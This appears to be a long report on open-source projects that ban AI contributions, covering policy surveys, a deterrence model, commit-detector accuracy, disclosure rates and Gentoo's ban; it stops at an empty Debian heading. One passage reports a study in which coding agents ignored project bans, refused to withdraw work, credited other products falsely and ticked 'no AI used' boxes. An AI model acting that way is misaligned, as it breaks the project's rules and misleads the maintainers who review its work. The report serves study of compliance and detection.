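# Governing AI use that cannot be detected: lessons from open-source contribution bans, universities and anti-doping

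## What a ban can do when breaches leave no trace

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, copy and change the code. Many open-source projects also accept changes from outsiders, who are often unpaid. Generative AI has altered how people write those changes. Chatbots and code-completion tools such as GitHub Copilot draft pieces of code, and coding agents carry out whole programming tasks by themselves. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, cite estimates that by early 2026 such agents had reached close to 30% of projects on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and 76% of new ones.

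Some open-source projects ban contributions made with AI. Like universities, research conferences and anti-doping bodies, they are trying to prevent something that people do in private, and that a careful person can do without leaving convincing evidence. Such a ban can still change what people do, but how much that helps depends on what the project wants from the ban and who obeys it.

### How code reaches a project

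A contributor usually starts by making a personal copy of the code, called a fork, and editing it there. Each recorded change is a commit. When the work is ready, the contributor opens a pull request, which proposes that the project accept one or more commits. GitHub's *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests* explains that collaborators then compare the old and new versions and review the changes before anything enters the main code. A maintainer decides what happens to the request and may ask questions, request changes, merge the work or close it. GitHub's *Pull requests* says forks suit open source because newcomers meet little friction and nobody has to coordinate beforehand. A maintainer's first contact with a stranger is therefore often a finished piece of code.

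Many projects also ask for a "Signed-off-by" line in the commit message, which takes a few keystrokes to add. By adding it, the contributor accepts the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, the sign-off is typically sent in the same email or commit message as the code.

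So the maintainer has the code, a description, perhaps a sign-off, and the contributor's answers to any questions. None of these reliably shows whether a careful contributor used AI.

A contribution ban is a project's rule against accepting code, text or reports made with generative AI. The video downloader yt-dlp "strictly forbids the usage of LLMs, agents, or any other AI tools" (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots). Other bans have exceptions. NLnet Labs' *LLM POLICY* lets a bug report include a fix suggested by an LLM, since it may help locate the fault. Elementary's *Generative AI Policy* allows machine translation of discussions into English, but not AI-written pull request descriptions.

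A disclosure rule allows AI use but requires contributors to declare it. Deno, a system for running JavaScript, requires them to mention AI tools in the pull request description. Using the tools carries no penalty, but maintainers reject work if they suspect undisclosed use. An attestation is a contributor's own statement about how the work was made, such as "no AI was used". It can also be implicit, because anyone who opens a pull request without comment under a ban implies that AI had no part in it.

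### What the ban is for

Contributors to Servo, a browser engine that developers embed in other software, debated in public whether a ban on AI output could be enforced. In May 2024, delan (2024) proposed a rule in *CONTRIBUTING* against LLM output in code, documentation, issues and comments, citing the burden on reviewers, correctness and security, copyright, and the ethics of how companies build and run AI tools. A reviewer, gterzian, replied, "I don't think we can enforce such a ban", and wanted to allow AI output that contributors had made reasonable efforts to check. Another reviewer, SimonSapin, agreed that a malicious contributor might slip through but thought the project should still call the behaviour unwelcome. delan argued that the difficulty of enforcement was a reason to take a clear stance, because uncertainty about the rule would make a hard task impossible. gterzian thought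 a nudge, such as telling contributors about the ethical issues, would work better.

Servo adopted the ban. Willison (2025) quoted it a year later with all four reasons still included, and Open Source Says No, a website that catalogues bans, confirmed it again in October 2026.

The two camps were partly failing to address each other's arguments. The value of a rule that people can break unseen depends on how much damage a hidden breach does, which varies greatly with the rule's aim.

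Projects worried about the legal origin of code can tolerate almost no breaches. The maintainers of QEMU, a machine emulator, consider the copyright status of AI output ill-defined, and those of NetBSD, an operating system, treat it as "presumed to be tainted code", as Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban*, report. If they are right to worry, one concealed contribution carries the doubt into every later copy of the program, and the good behaviour of all the other contributors does nothing to remove it. (gterzian observed that Servo's licence disclaims warranty, so the legal risk would fall on users and perhaps on contributors who had made false statements. That changes who suffers from a breach and leaves the number of tolerable breaches where it was.)

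If a ban is meant to protect quality, compliance matters only where review fails. gterzian argued that maintainers can spot a badly prepared pull request without any detector, while nobody can know whether a decent one contains a single line that Copilot completed, and it hardly matters. delan replied that reviewers cannot tell good from bad so easily. Someone who accepts machine output is reviewing code instead of writing it and is always tempted to approve it without enough scrutiny, and a browser engine has to withstand hostile input. On that view, the ban is meant to prevent subtle faults that a second reader would also miss.

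A ban can save reviewers' time even if some contributors secretly break it. Maintainers complain about the volume of submissions. Those of Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, receive thousand-line AI-generated changes for features nobody requested, and those of the web framework FastAPI speak of "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort". A contributor who hides their AI use but tests everything and answers questions well takes no more of a reviewer's time than any other contributor. If a ban turns away half of the careless submissions, it saves roughly half of the time they would have taken.

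Some maintainers care more about the contributor than the contribution. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Loris Cro (2026) of the Zig Software Foundation, which develops the programming language Zig, describes helping newcomers as a bet on the person. Cro concedes that a maintainer could often write the change faster alone, but expects the benefit to come in later years, from people who have learnt the code and earned trust. Cro says critics who object that nobody can tell whether a contribution came from an LLM have "completely missed the point". LLVM, a large compiler project that otherwise permits AI tools, has a similar purpose in banning them on issues marked "good first issue", which it says exist for newcomers to learn from. A newcomer who secretly breaks such a ban misses a lesson and wastes a reviewer's patience, but those who comply still learn.

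Whether a ban made on ethical grounds needs full compliance depends on the project's aim. The elementary project objects to intellectual property theft, environmental impact and the devaluing of labour. If a project wants to reduce such harms, its ban helps a little each time someone gives up the tools, even if others keep using them. A project that wants no part in the harms needs everyone to comply, like the project worried about copyright, and can never confirm that they do.

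The more common aims seem to be those a ban can still serve when only some contributors comply. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a comparison of more than 80 organisations by the analyst firm RedMonk, finds that most policies put code quality and reviewers' workload ahead of copyright. RedMonk acknowledges that its ratings are one reader's judgement of each policy. Bans began in kernels, drivers and other low-level code and have since spread to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP.

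### What projects have written down

The fullest count of AI policies comes from Hora and colleagues, who reported in September 2026 on the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub. They searched contribution guidelines and similar files and found policies in 245 repositories, about one in eight. They added 36 well-known projects and organisations by hand, which made 281 policies, and classified each one manually. As a check, two of the researchers separately labelled the same 30 policies and agreed on 90% of the labels.

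Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. The balance is different for what people write to each other:

| Number of policies, of 281 | Forbid AI | Permit or encourage it | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 42 | 234 | 5 |
| Communication with maintainers | 78 | 41 | 162 |
| Issues, bugs and security reports | 41 | 47 | 193 |

Only 15 policies forbid AI for every kind of contribution. Policies that permit it usually set conditions. A person must review, understand or test the work under 67.3% of policies, and 48.8% of policies require disclosure. Disclosure has no standard form. Most projects that name a place for it ask for it in the pull request description, and others ask for a tag such as "Assisted-by" in the commit message. The maintainers of the Python library Requests, however, tell contributors to delete any tag that credits an LLM as co-author.

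The survey also recorded 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI submissions. Closing pull requests with little or no review accounts for 48.4% of them, blocking users for 20.8%, and refusing fully autonomous agents for 13.8%. Maintainers can close a poor pull request without proving where it came from, so the most common measure relies on what they can see.

Yang and colleagues found a higher share of bans. Of the 67 projects they studied, they put 14 (20.9%) in a prohibitionist group, 40 in a group that admits AI under special conditions, and 13 in a group that applies its ordinary quality standards to everyone. Likely reasons for the difference are that they read the policies as of February 2026, gave each project one label for its dominant reasoning, and found 30 of the 67 by following links from other projects' policy debates, which probably favours projects with strong views. They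 say they are not estimating how common bans are. Their grouping does show that the word "ban" is imprecise, since 43% of the projects in the conditional group also exclude some class of AI material outright.

It is hard to say whether bans are spreading. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found 78% of 118 policies permissive, and Hora and colleagues take the rise to 83.3% in a later study as a sign that projects are not tightening up. The comparison is weak because the earlier study counted policies that *discourage* AI as non-permissive, including one from the social network Mastodon that uses the words "generally do not encourage", while the later study counted only those that forbid it. Individual projects have moved in both directions. The search engine Meilisearch had a disclosure rule in August 2026, and by 11 November Open Source Says No listed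 it as refusing AI content in all external contributions. NetBox, a network documentation tool, dropped its ban and wrote guidance for coding agents.

All these figures describe rules and don't measure whether people follow them. Yang and colleagues write that little is known about how often people comply with disclosure rules, and Hora and colleagues leave the question of whether contributors and maintainers follow the policies to future work.

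### When concealment pays

A simple model helps in the meantime. Suppose a contributor could write a change with AI, against the rules, and say nothing. Let *b* be the benefit of doing so, *p* the chance that maintainers obtain proof, *F* the penalty if they do, and *c* the personal cost of lying, which covers a bad conscience as well as the strain of keeping up the story. The contributor conceals when

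*b* > *pF* + *c*.

If AI saves 4 hours of work, the chance of proof is 2%, and the penalty is as bad as losing 100 hours, then the expected penalty is 0.02 × 100 = 2 hours. Concealing AI use then gains 2 hours on average, so the ban deters only people who mind lying at least as much as losing 2 hours of work.

To deter people who do not mind lying at all, the project would have to double the chance of proof to 4% or the penalty to 200 hours. Both are hard, because careful users leave no proof and the worst a volunteer project can do is exclude someone and perhaps tell other projects. That threat is strongest for established contributors, whom maintainers have least reason to suspect. A contributor of ten years' standing may value their place at far more than 100 hours, but a stranger with a new account might value theirs at 5 hours, which makes the expected penalty 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 hours, or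 six minutes.

A ban deters less as AI tools improve. If AI saved 8 hours on the same change, and the chance of proof and the penalty stayed the same, a contributor's reluctance to lie would have to be worth 6 hours for the ban to deter them.

Maintainers can punish on suspicion instead of requiring proof, but they will then punish an innocent contributor with some probability *q*. Because honest contributors also risk punishment, a would-be concealer weighs only the extra risk from concealing, and the condition becomes *b* > (*p* − *q*)*F* + *c*. If acting on suspicion catches 10% of concealers and 5% of honest contributors, the deterrent is 0.05 × 100 = 5 hours. That exceeds the 4 hours saved, so it stops even people who feel no shame about concealing. But each honest contribution now also carries an expected loss of 5 hours, more than AI would have saved its author. Rejecting a single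 pull request on suspicion, as Deno's maintainers do, is a much smaller *F*, so it harms honest contributors less but also deters concealers less.

When *p* is low and *F* is limited, a ban deters mainly through *c*. SimonSapin and delan have a case here, because a clear prohibition turns an unconsidered habit into a knowing breach, and some people will mind that. It has less effect on the contributor in gterzian's example, who has Copilot switched on in their editor and does not think of accepting a suggestion as AI use. The *Generative AI / LLM Policy* of attrs, another Python library, draws the opposite conclusion from the same low *p*. It says the maintainers "can't realistically police" how people write pull requests and so do not try, and instead requires that a human own the copyright in every change.

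### Who leaves and who stays

People differ in how much they mind lying, so they respond differently to a ban. Suppose that of 100 contributors who use AI, 60 would give up more than the threshold of 2 hours to avoid lying, and 40 would give up less. Under a ban, the 60 stop using AI or leave the project, while the 40 keep using it and say nothing. Under a disclosure rule without penalty, the 60 label their work because they have no reason to hide their AI use. The 40 may do the same, but in the worst case they still say nothing.

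| Rule | Still using AI | Labelled | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ban | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Disclosure rule without penalty | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The ban cuts AI use by more than half, which helps a project short of reviewers. But the whole reduction comes from people who would have disclosed their use, and every remaining AI user is prepared to deceive the maintainers. Suppose the project also has 100 contributors who never use AI. If the 60 honest users leave, 40 of the remaining 140 contributors are concealed users, or 29%, the same share as among unmarked contributors under the disclosure rule. If the 60 stay and write by hand, the share is 40 in 200, or 20%. At either share, the ban fails a project whose concern is copyright.

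Losing the honest users matters less to a project that can easily replace them. Cro thinks it matters little to Zig, which receives more pull requests than its core team can handle and can choose among many people who do not use LLMs. A small project with three regular contributors could not assume it would find replacements.

The disclosure column also assumes that "without penalty" holds in practice. Yang and colleagues note that contributors may fear being treated differently if they label their work as AI-assisted. The same inequality applies, with *b* now the trouble a contributor avoids by omitting the label. If a label brings one extra hour of questions, all 60 still disclose, since even the least scrupulous of them faces an expected penalty of 2 hours and counts lying as equivalent to losing 2 more. If it brings 5 hours, the least scrupulous begin to omit it.

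### When a statement carries information

A tick-box attestation takes everyone the same few seconds. At most, it screens out the 60 who mind lying, because they will not tick it falsely. Everyone left will tick it, including the 40 concealers, so a maintainer who sees the tick knows no more than before.

The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s that education can tell employers something about applicants' ability, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier to acquire than others do. By the same reasoning, an attestation about a contribution is informative only if making it places a greater burden on a liar than on an honest person, and if acceptance is worth that burden to the honest person but not to the liar.

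Suppose a project asks contributors to explain their changes and answer questions about them. This takes 1 hour for a contributor who wrote the change, and 5 hours for one who concealed their AI use and never understood the code, mostly to work out what the code does. If acceptance is worth 3 hours of work to either of them, the first gains 3 − 1 = 2 hours and goes ahead, while the second would lose 5 − 3 = 2 hours and stays away. The requirement deters the second contributor without anyone having to prove AI use.

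Writing a patch used to provide such a signal without maintainers having to ask for one. According to LLVM, maintainers would often review any change sent to them because posting one was a sign of interest from a possible long-term contributor. Now that a patch takes so little effort to produce, LLVM requires contributors to be "able to answer questions about their work" during review. Cro describes some pull requests to Zig that looked fine and came with an explicit claim that no LLM was involved, but whose contributors were found out when they passed on a model's mistaken replies in the follow-up discussion.

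A contributor's explanation shows whether they understand the code, but not how it was produced. Someone who generated a change with AI and then studied it closely can explain it about as easily as someone who wrote it by hand. Projects that care about quality, reviewers' time or the growth of newcomers may accept this, since such a contributor has done most of what they hoped for. But a project that objects to AI on copyright or ethical grounds has let in the code it meant to keep out.

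The test also deters honest people. A shy beginner, or someone writing in a third language, may need 4 hours to give an explanation that takes a fluent veteran 1 hour. If it takes them that long, they will stay away, just as people concealing AI use do. Exceptions for translation, like elementary's, reduce the time for some of them.

The gap between 1 hour and 5 also depends on the concealer having to explain the work without AI. That may be one good reason why nearly twice as many policies forbid AI in conversation as in code, although AI use is no easier to detect in a typed reply than in a patch. The people Cro describes revealed their AI use because the model's answers were wrong. If the model answered correctly, the concealer's 5 hours might shrink to 2, and faking the explanation would then save an hour overall.

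## How well AI-written code can be detected, and how much of it is declared

How well a ban deters people who don't mind lying depends on *p*, the chance that maintainers obtain proof of AI use. Proof is sometimes easy to find, because many coding agents commit under their own accounts or add a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the commit message. When neither is present, maintainers have only the commit itself to judge by, and the largest test so far suggests that this is rarely enough to prove AI use.

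### Detecting agents without their signatures

*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories across three 15-month periods: before AI coding assistants existed, after they had spread, and from June 2025 to August 2026, when agents were in wide use. The last period included 169,761 commits by five agents, 83% of them by Claude Code, and 2,654,096 that the researchers labelled human.

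The researchers labelled a commit as agent-written if it came from the account of Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Google Jules, or if its message named Claude as co-author. They labelled it as human-written if it carried no recognised sign of AI and did not come from an ordinary bot. They then masked the signatures by deleting attribution lines, generation notices, vendors' templates and links to the tools, and replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others, so that the detectors could not rely on patterns specific to one project.

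They measured ranking by ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Flagging commits also requires a cut-off score. Recall is the share of agent commits that score above the cut-off, and precision is the share of commits above it that are agent commits.

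| What the detector uses | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 measured features, such as message length | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |
| Words of the message and the code change | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| Words of the message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| Words of the code change only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

The best detector ranked an agent commit above a human one about 86 times in 100, but at its cut-off it missed half of the agent commits, and two thirds of the commits it flagged were labelled human. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model given 16 labelled examples, did no better. On a smaller sample, it ranked the agent commit higher about 80 times in 100 (an AUC of 0.802), and the researchers calculate that on the real mix of commits, only 14.3% of those it flagged would be agent commits.

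Detectors of AI-written commits get most of their signal from the commit message and very little from the code. In the typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words and the median human one has 10. A detector that used only the length of the message and the number of lines and files changed reached an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as the detector with 32 features. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the word-based detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. With the code change alone, the AUC was 0.533, barely better than guessing.

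So the detectors largely identified certain tools by their long messages. This is a problem for a project that wants to keep out AI-written *code*, because a conscientious person who explains every change at length looks like an agent. The difference is also shrinking, as people's own messages and changes grew longer over the three periods, possibly because they were using AI.

Detectors also perform poorly on commits from tools absent from their training data. When Claude Code was left out, the word-based detector had an AUC of 0.524 for its commits. The feature-based detector had an AUC of 0.702, but with the cut-off chosen on the other agents, it detected only 5 in every 1,000 Claude Code commits. When Copilot was left out, the AUCs were 0.630 and 0.706, respectively. AUCs were higher for three less common agents, though these were based on far fewer commits.

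A detector's performance drifts even on a familiar tool. A feature-based detector trained in June 2025 and not updated had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The researchers tentatively attribute the drop and recovery to a template in Copilot's messages that became rarer for a while and then came back. A maintainer using such a detector would have had no way of noticing the drop.

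### Why most flagged commits carry the human label

The best detector's precision is only about one third, in large part because agents made just 5.9% of the commits in the main test. Out of 10,000 commits, that is 590 by agents and 9,410 with the human label. The detector catches 49.7% of the agent commits, or 293. These are 33.2% of everything it flags, so it flags about 883 commits in all, of which 590 carry the human label. That is a false positive rate of only 6.3%, but there are 16 times as many human-labelled commits as agent ones, so false positives outnumber correct detections by about two to one.

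In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* the false positive rate and *s* the share of commits made by agents, then

precision = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*)).

If *r* and *f* stay at 0.497 and 0.063, the same detector gives very different results in different projects:

| Share of commits made by agents | Precision | Wrongly flagged, per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 11 |
| 20% | 66% | 34 |
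| 5.9% | 33% | 67 |
| 1% | 7% | 93 |

A project with an effective ban belongs near the bottom of the table. If the ban cuts agent commits from 20% to 1%, the share of the detector's flags that are correct falls from two in three to one in fourteen. Universities had the same problem with detectors for student essays.

A stricter cut-off does not make the feature-based detector reliable. Of the 1% of commits it scored highest, only 31.6% were written by agents, and these made up 5.3% of all the agents' commits.

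Some published scores are much higher. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.2% and concludes that fingerprinting lets maintainers enforce AI policies. Ghaleb's later system, *AgenTag* (2026), scores 96%. Both scores measure how well the system identifies which of several known agents wrote a pull request, given that one of them did. A maintainer enforcing a ban needs to know whether an agent was involved at all. AgenTag can also separate agents from people, but Ghaleb tested this on samples with equal numbers of each, the case shown in the top row of the table.

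The choice of score can also hide the problem. AgenTag reports a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each class in proportion to the class's size. Most of the flags raised by Horikawa and colleagues' best detector are wrong, but its weighted F1 on the full set of commits is 0.919, compared with 0.912 for a detector that never flags anything.

All these precision figures are uncertain because "human" means only that a commit had no recognised signature. Some of the 200 apparent false positives may therefore be unsigned AI work. Ghaleb found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests that a widely used dataset had labelled human. Horikawa and colleagues left out OpenAI's Codex because their rules could not identify its commits, so any unsigned Codex work was presumably counted among the human commits.

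Unsigned AI work among the commits labelled "human" could make the detector's measured precision of 33% (293 / 883) much too low. Suppose 5% of those 9,410 commits, or 470, were AI work, and the detector caught them at its usual rate. Then 234 of the 590 apparent false positives would be correct, and precision would be (293 + 234) / 883 = 60%. If the hidden share were 10%, precision would be 86%. The data cannot show which figure is closest to the truth. The labels can err the other way, since a commit with an agent's signature may contain much human work, and the researchers say they do not know the overall direction of the bias. They also warn that finding commits whose signatures they had masked is a different task from finding agent use that someone chose not to disclose.

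A detector of unknown precision is nearly as unhelpful to a maintainer judging one pull request as a detector known to have low precision. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. None of its commits had an agent's signature. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had supplied only autocompletion. The available evidence, including the size of the change, does not settle who was right. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detector scores can help maintainers decide what to review first, but that only disclosure identifies which commits an agent wrote.

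### Why a count can be right when the accusations are wrong

The same imperfect detector can give a good estimate of how much AI use there is in a large body of code. Suppose it flags 50% of AI commits and 6% of human ones, and that it flags 1,500 of 10,000 new commits. If α is the unknown AI share, then

0.15 = 0.50α + 0.06(1 − α),

which gives α = 0.09 / 0.44, or about 20%. With 10,000 commits, chance alone puts this estimate off by less than two percentage points in most samples. Yet nearly a third of the 1,500 flagged commits are human. The estimate is sound because the *number* of false positives is predictable and can be subtracted, although nobody knows which commits they are.

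Researchers can also estimate how much of a collection of texts is AI-written without judging each text. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang and colleagues (2024) did this for peer reviews at AI conferences. They considered detectors unstable, so they compared word frequencies instead. They had a language model write reviews from the instructions given to human reviewers, and measured how often words occurred in human reviews and in the generated ones. They then looked for the mixture of the two that best explained the word frequencies in the reviews under study. They checked the method on artificial collections with a known share of AI text.

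In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on Python functions known to be written by humans or by AI. The human examples included functions from 2018, before capable generative models were available. They applied the classifier to a large collection of GitHub code and estimated that AI generated roughly 29–30% of the Python functions from US contributors at the end of 2024, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026).

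Estimates like these depend on the detector's error rates not changing. If people's style has changed so that the detector in the example now flags 9% of human commits instead of 6%, the same 1,500 flags imply an AI share of 15%, not 20%. A bigger sample would not correct this error. The longer human commits that Horikawa and colleagues found are a reason to take the risk of such a change seriously, especially where the human examples are old. The sample must also resemble the population or be reweighted to match it, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) did for 5.1 million web pages.

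Other studies count the traces that AI tools leave. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for agents' signatures and configuration files in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) puts traceable AI use at 17% of pull requests in AI research and development repositories by mid-2026, and describes this figure as a minimum.

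Counts of detected AI-written code can fall far below the true number. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several methods. A common shortcut, searching for the tool's account as author, found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Even the combined total is a lower bound. In an earlier snapshot, 28,909 projects contained a configuration file for Cursor, but no commits could be attributed to Cursor.

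### What contributors declare

Declarations of AI use are even rarer. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) searched the text of pull requests and the attribution lines of commits in 11 quantum computing projects and 8 other scientific projects written in Python. It first removed repeated template text so that a project's request for disclosure would not be counted as a disclosure.

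| January to September 2026 | Quantum projects | Comparison projects |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with an AI disclosure (median project) | 0.43% | 4.56% |
| Commits with an AI disclosure (median project) | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| Projects whose pull request template asks for disclosure | 3 of 11 | 8 of 8 |

How often contributors follow the rule is unknown, because nobody knows how many pull requests should have declared AI use. If contributors used AI in 5% of pull requests, a disclosure rate of 4.56% would mean that they declared it about nine times in ten, but if they used it in 50%, they declared it only about one time in eleven. Li and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on use.

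Much AI use in the quantum projects probably goes undeclared, judging by the same study's survey of the quantum open-source community. Of the 917 people who answered a question about AI, 715 (78%) said they used it for quantum tasks. This figure can't be combined with the disclosure rate to estimate how much use is undeclared, because the survey counts people and includes tasks such as reading papers, while the disclosure rate counts pull requests, and one person may open dozens of them or none. The survey also doesn't show whether the people concerned were breaking any rule, and eight of the eleven quantum projects do not ask about AI use in their templates.

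One person or repository can also account for most of the disclosures. In one project, half of the 2026 commits carried a disclosure, but one maintainer had written 1,107 of those 1,145 commits. In data from February 2024, *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found 1,292 admissions of AI use, of which 1,000 came from a single repository that reused Copilot's descriptions of pull requests as commit messages.

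Some tools write the disclosure line themselves, so many disclosures are not decisions by contributors. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) found explicit credit in 80.5% of commits connected with Claude and 9.0% of those connected with Copilot. Kraishan collected the commits by searching for messages that mentioned AI, which left out people who used AI without mentioning it, so these figures are not disclosure rates. The tools' default behavior is a more likely cause of the gap than a difference in their users' honesty.

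In Kraishan's data, commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments than those that didn't, but the tone of the replies stayed neutral. This suggests that contributors avoid a modest amount of extra scrutiny by leaving the label off, although labelled and unlabelled commits may differ in other ways that attract questions.

Tool settings add to the uncertainty. Robbes and colleagues note that users can switch off all the traces that agents leave in commits. According to Horikawa and colleagues, Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with their own text, and Cursor lets users or administrators turn its attribution off. Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases of Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor. A software update can therefore raise or lower the number of tags without any change in how much people use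 AI or how willing they are to disclose it.

An AI tag may be missing because the project tells contributors to remove it, as the Requests library and some others do. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) is a census of the instruction files that projects write for agents. Among projects that set rules for commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. But for pull request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosure and 1.9% prohibit it.

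Developers occasionally say openly that they removed AI attribution to keep people from knowing which code was generated. The creator of Lutris, a program for managing games on Linux, did so in March 2026. The headline of GamingOnLinux's *Lutris now being built with Claude AI* (2026) puts the decision after a backlash. But according to the developer's message, quoted in the article, the developer had removed Claude's co-authorship from the commits a few days earlier, suspecting that the issue might come up. The message wished readers "good luck figuring out what's generated and what is not". After more criticism, the developer restored the attribution on 13 March. The developer was in charge of the project and was not evading a ban, but the episode shows that the evidence used in trace-based counts is easy to remove, and that the prospect of criticism can be reason enough to remove it.

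### Whether people obey bans

No published study appears to have measured how often people comply with a contribution ban, and Hora and colleagues also left the question open. Maintainers have impressions, some well informed, and there are individual cases, such as contributors who inadvertently revealed their AI use in pull requests to Zig. Neither kind of evidence shows how many people broke a rule without being noticed.

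The closest thing to a direct test is *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), which tested four coding agents on 106 real issues from 49 repositories with written AI rules. The agents worked in isolated copies of the repositories and could read the project's files. The researchers checked the record of each run to see whether the agent had followed the rules.

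In repositories that ban AI contributions, no agent declined the work because of the ban in any of 118 unaided runs. The agents rarely checked the rules. Across all types of rule, they opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs, excluding runs where the tool loaded the rule automatically. When the researchers put the text of the ban in a file that the agents did load, GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs and the other three never refused. When the researchers then told agents that they had broken the ban and asked them to withdraw the work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied most often, in 7 of 30 cases, and GPT-5.5 never did.

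Agents complied more often with rules that only required an extra step. Without help, the four agents truthfully disclosed their involvement in 17% to 40% of the runs where a rule required it. After one correction, two of them did so in at least 96%. Some disclosures were false because the agent named another company's product as the author. In some runs, an agent ticked a box in the pull request template stating that no AI had been used.

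Newer models have since replaced the four in the test and may behave differently. The result still matters for human compliance, because someone who hands an issue to an agent and submits what comes back can break a ban without having seen it and file a false attestation without having read it. The personal cost of lying, *c*, cannot deter someone who does not know they are lying. A project can reduce this problem by making contributors read the rule before they submit, but Yang and colleagues conclude that projects cannot rely on agents to enforce a ban on themselves.

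In principle, researchers could measure the effect of bans by using the population method to estimate the AI share in projects with and without one. A single project would usually be too small. Suppose a project with a ban has 400 commits a year, 3% of them AI-written. With a recall of 0.497 and a false positive rate of 0.063, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so researchers could not distinguish 3% from zero. Pooling 100 such projects would cut the margin to 0.6 points. But researchers would then need to know the false positive rate very precisely, because an error of one point in it would move the estimate by more than two points. They could not safely measure that rate on a project's older commits, because the way people write commits has changed, or on recent ones without knowing which were written by humans.

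Such a study would also measure AI use, not whether contributors obeyed a ban. The AI share could fall after a ban because some contributors stopped using the tools, because others left, or both. To distinguish these effects, researchers would have to follow individual contributors over time, or ask them in a way that makes it safe to admit breaking the rules, as some surveys of athletes do.

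## Gentoo and Zig: bans that rest on honesty

Some projects banned AI contributions knowing they could not check who obeyed. Two of them, Gentoo and Zig, left a good record of what they expected from the ban. Gentoo is a Linux distribution, a complete operating system assembled from thousands of separately developed programs. Debian, another distribution, considered the same kind of ban in 2024 and 2026 and declined to adopt it both times.

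### Gentoo's request

On 27 February 2024, the Gentoo developer Michał Górny proposed that contributors should not use ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot or similar tools for anything they made for Gentoo. That covered code, documentation, messages, bug reports and ebuilds, the scripts that Gentoo uses to build each program. Arsenović (2024), in *RFC*, quoted the proposal in full while supporting it. Górny gave three grounds:

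- Copyright: companies had trained the models on copyrighted material, so the output might include code that Gentoo could not legally use.
- Quality: LLMs are good at plausible nonsense, and Gentoo could not rely on every contributor to be careful.
- Ethics: the AI business wasted energy, gave employers an excuse for layoffs and helped spammers.

Most early replies were enthusiastic. Rich Freeman objected that contributors already certified the origin of their work by signing off on the DCO and were responsible for its quality, so Gentoo only needed to remind them of this. On ethics, Freeman feared that a project that drives out the 10% who disagree with each new position will eventually have nobody left. Ulrich Mueller replied that the ban would usefully clarify how the existing rule applied to AI output.

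Sam James worried that the ban was "slightly performative", because Gentoo could not really enforce it and had to rely on honesty, but did not see that as a reason not to try. In *RFC*, Górny (2024) agreed that reliable detection was not feasible. Even if it were, Górny did not want Gentoo to pursue everything that looked like AI output. The point was "to make a statement that we don't want these" and to ask people kindly not to send them.

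The Gentoo Council approved the ban unanimously on 14 April 2024, as Górny announced. Gentoo's *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024) forbids any content created "with the assistance of" AI language tools, with no exception for translation or spelling. The Council can reconsider if someone makes the case for a tool without the three problems. The text was unchanged a year later. It sets no penalty or procedure and does not say who decides disputed cases, and no enforcement has become widely known. This fits the intent of the rule's author, who did not want anyone to hunt for breaches.

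A request that some people ignore helps least with the copyright aim, as with NetBSD's rule on "tainted code". The policy also does not cover upstream software (programs that a distribution packages but others develop), even if those developers write it with AI. This excludes much of what Gentoo's users run.

### Debian's two decisions

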